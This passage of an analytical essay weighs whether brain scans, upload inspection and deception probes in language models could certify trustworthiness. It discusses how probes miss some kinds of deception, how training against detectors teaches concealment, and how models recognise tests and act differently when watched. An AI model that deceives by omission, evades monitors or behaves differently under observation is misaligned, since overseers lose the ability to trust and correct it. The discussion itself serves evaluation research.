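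That trick leaves traces in the brain's motor areas, so a careful examiner might notice it. In 2019, Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues tested a purely mental trick in *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*. Twenty students in Padua each hid a secret digit. To beat the test, they concentrated on the secret digit's font and color, and called up personal memories when they saw the other digits. With activity averaged over seven brain regions, the trick reduced accuracy from 0.86 to 0.71 on the index used earlier for polygraphs (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfection). A whole-brain analysis was less accurate to begin with, but the trick did not significantly reduce its accuracy. With only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

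More fundamentally, participants in most experiments lie because the experimenter told them to, and *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a briefing on law and neuroscience, reports that many researchers doubt whether following such instructions is lying at all. Brain measurements may also miss habitual liars, the people a certifier would most want to catch. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions*, a study of 32 adults that measured brain activity with infrared light, could pick out people who lied infrequently but not people who lied often, perhaps because practiced liars need less effort to hold back the truth.

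### Brain measures and lasting traits

Certifying character requires measuring lasting dispositions rather than a passing state such as lying. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people to measure how closely brain features track differences in mental ability and mental health. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the typical correlation between one brain feature and one measure of ability or mental health was 0.01. The largest correlation that held up in a fresh sample was 0.16. At that strength, a brain feature would correctly predict which of two people scores higher about 55% of the time.

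Smaller studies had reported much stronger links, but the typical brain-imaging study has only about 25 participants, so few that chance can move a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction. Marek and colleagues found that even with several hundred people, only about 5% of these links would replicate.

Better scanners would not necessarily help. Repeated measurements of the thickness of the brain's outer layer agreed almost perfectly (above 0.96), yet thickness was only weakly linked to the traits. Measures of how activity in different regions rises and falls together were noisier, with a reliability of 0.48 in the children, but correcting a correlation of 0.16 for that much noise raises it only to 0.23. An upload's record would include far finer details, such as the strength of individual connections. These might be more informative, but nobody has been able to check.

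In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023), Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied that methods combining many brain features need fewer people. Marek and colleagues had also found such methods more robust. However, a link can replicate reliably and still be too weak to judge an individual.

None of these is a measure of moral character, but Sun and Schwitzgebel's review of research on morally relevant traits is no more encouraging. In one study, altruistic kidney donors differed from other people in the size of the right amygdala, a region involved in responding to fear, by 0.93 standard deviations. That is a large effect for psychology, but the two groups still overlapped by about 65%. Genetic tests would miss a change in character, because a terrible person who became admirable would get the same result before and after. An upload would also get the same result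 before and after an edit if testers used the original person's genes. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that existing biological measures are "either too indirect or too noisy" to judge how moral an individual is, and they expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

*Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known attempt to predict misconduct from the brain. The researchers scanned 96 men about to leave prison in New Mexico while the men did a task that required them to press a button when they saw an X but not a K. Since 84% of the letters were X's, pressing became a habit, and on average the men wrongly pressed for a quarter of the K's. The researchers measured how strongly the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people notice and correct errors, responded to these mistakes.

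Over the next four years, police rearrested 60% of the men with weaker responses and 46% of those with stronger ones. After allowing for age, psychopathy, drug use and other risk factors, the researchers found that the odds of rearrest were about twice as high for men with weaker responses. The researchers still doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing ways of assessing risk.

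In *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?* (2013), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack used their published data to test how well the measure would predict rearrest in men whose outcomes were not used to build the model. He repeatedly fitted the model to 90% of the men and tested it on the remaining 10%. The average prediction error, where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.214 without the brain measure to 0.207 with it, an improvement he called "exceedingly small".

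The original team's later analyses looked more impressive, but they used the same group of men. Allen reports in *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (2021) that adding the brain measure raised the chance of correctly picking which of two men would be rearrested from 68% to over 75%. Poldrack objected that this analysis, unlike his own, still did not test predictions on new people. Another analysis, which covered 45 of the men and added recordings of brain waves, reached 83%.

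Allen, whose adviser was Aharoni, ran a harder test on 290 other men and 248 women. For the men, the brain measure did not significantly improve predictions within four years of release. Among the women, stronger responses were linked to more nonviolent rearrests, the opposite of the predicted direction. That result only just reached significance (p = 0.046) on a one-sided test, which normally counts only effects in the predicted direction. Adding the measure raised the accuracy index for the women from 0.681 to 0.695. Allen also found a marginal link with violent crime in men over a longer period and describes the overall support as modest.

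Even if the finding had replicated, a certifier would have learned little from it about how a mind would use power. The task measures whether people can stop themselves from pressing a button, and arrest records miss criminals who plan carefully. An upload that could wait years to stage a coup would presumably have excellent impulse control.

### Detectors inside AI models

AI developers have something close to the access that an upload's operator would have. While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and developers can read every number exactly. A probe is a simple detector trained on these lists. A common type calculates

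chance of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

where *x* is the list of numbers, *w* gives a weight to each one, *w*·*x* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant. Researchers collect internal states from honest and deceptive answers, then adjust *w* and *b* until the formula gives high values for the deceptive ones and low values for the rest.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, trained on short factual statements such as "the blue whale is the largest mammal". The researchers told the model to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, and paired both instructions with the same opening words. A probe therefore could not rely on the wording of the statement, and the paper concludes that the probes detect an intention to deceive more than any particular content. The researchers then tested the probes on ten quite different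 collections of deceptive answers.

As the title suggests, no single probe was enough, and the paper argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. One of its comparisons picks the best probe for each collection after seeing how all of them did. This shows how well the probes could do if a tester always knew which one to use, but a tester facing a new kind of deception would not know. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) addresses the same problem by training probes on role-play and testing them on three other kinds of deception. It reduces the model's internal states to 100 main patterns and studies which of these a probe should use to work on unfamiliar cases.

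Instructed lies are as much of a concern when probing a model as in brain scanning, so *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares probes trained on lies a model was told to tell with probes trained on lies it told unprompted. It also distinguishes making something up from leaving something out, and cites a finding that some kinds of deception look different inside a model while others overlap heavily.

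The type of error matters as much as the error rate. A deception detector with a 4% false-alarm rate, like the method described earlier for translating a model's internal activity into sentences, would wrongly flag 40 of every 1,000 honest statements. Missed lies could be worse. If a probe misses 10% of lies at random, the chance that it misses five in a row is one in 100,000, so it would soon catch a habitual liar. But if the 10% it misses are all the lies by omission, it will never catch a mind that deceives only by leaving things out.

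Training a mind against such a detector can teach it to conceal its deception instead of giving it up, which is Goodhart's law again.

### What complete access would leave unsolved

Some of these difficulties would disappear with an upload. The scanner in Aharoni and colleagues' study recorded blood flow every two seconds in blocks several millimeters across. An upload's operator could read the exact state of every simulated neuron and replay any moment to look for tricks such as hidden finger movements. Testers could also compare thousands of occasions on which copies of one mind lied or told the truth. Marek and colleagues note that comparisons within one person show larger effects than comparisons between people.

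Testers with complete access to a brain or to code would still have to work out what the recorded states mean. To learn which pattern marks dishonesty, they need examples of honest and dishonest behavior, which they have to find by watching conduct. If the examples come from dice games, the testers will have a marker for cheating at dice, which may or may not also detect embezzlement. They would have no real examples of seizing a country to learn from.

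Suppose that an internal marker has a correlation of 0.9 with honesty in staged tests, and that honesty in those tests has a correlation of 0.3 with honesty in high office. If *a* and *b* are these two correlations, the marker's own correlation with honesty in office must lie within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

This gives a range from −0.15 to 0.69. The marker could be much better than the tests used to check it, or worse than useless, and the researchers couldn't tell which from their data. If the marker agreed with the tests perfectly, the formula would give exactly 0.3, so the marker would be no better than the tests.

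Instead of relying on markers, testers could try to find the intention itself, such as a plan to arrest the opposition. Finding one would be a strong reason to refuse a certificate, but any method of translating neural activity into plans would need checking against cases where testers already knew what the mind was planning. Failing to find a plan would prove little, because someone who will abuse power in ten years may not have thought of it yet.

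Editing a mind makes validation even harder, because the edit may change which pattern accompanies lying, just as it may change what a questionnaire item means to the person answering. Testers would have to validate the marker again on the edited mind.

### Changing the mechanism to see what it does

Testers who can edit a mind can check whether a pattern in it causes a behavior or is only correlated with it. Suppose a pattern appears whenever copies of an upload lie. Testers could suppress it in fresh copies and put them in the same situations. If the copies stop lying, the pattern probably helps to produce the lies. If they go on lying, the pattern was only a symptom, and the testers can no longer use it to detect lies in those copies.

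A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the pattern it detects causes anything. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that being able to detect deception in AI models doesn't always mean being able to control it. It also cites a finding that the internal pattern for recognizing a subject is separate from the one for refusing to answer questions about it.

In people, evidence from changes to the brain is often stronger than evidence from scans. Marek and colleagues note that studies of brain damage and of deliberate interventions find larger effects than studies that compare ordinary people. The patient EVR is a dramatic example. Allen cites experiments in which weak electric currents applied to the head reduced aggression and intentions to commit aggressive crimes, but much of the evidence came from participants' own reports. Like evidence from scans, causal evidence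 has to rely on some measure of conduct.

Its main advantage is that it can support predictions about new situations. The editors of the accountant's upload might claim to have made her more honest by reducing her fear of embarrassment. Testers could restore the fear in some edited copies and predict how they would behave in scenes the editors had never used. These copies should go back to covering up their mistakes, but should be no more likely than before to keep a client's overpayment. Other copies should receive an unrelated alteration for comparison. If the predictions came true across many kinds of scene, testers would have good reason to expect the edited accountant to be more honest in embarrassing situations they had never staged. A correlation between a marker and honesty in the old scenes would support that conclusion much less strongly.

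This could greatly strengthen a claim that an edit has made a mind more honest, but it would do less to support a promise never to seize power. Testers might find a mechanism that restrains ambition and show that removing it leads to disaster. That would prove the mechanism matters, but not that it will keep working after ten years of flattery, or that no other part of the mind could overcome it.

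Inspection might help more by improving the staged tests. Detecting a belief such as "somebody is watching me" is easier to validate than detecting a trait such as honesty, because testers can control whether anybody is watching and what the upload has good reason to believe. Once they had found the mechanism behind that belief, they could weaken the belief during a staged chance to take power, much as Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. An attempt to take power would then reveal what the ordinary tests had missed, but good behavior would not show whether the unaltered mind would behave the same way in office.
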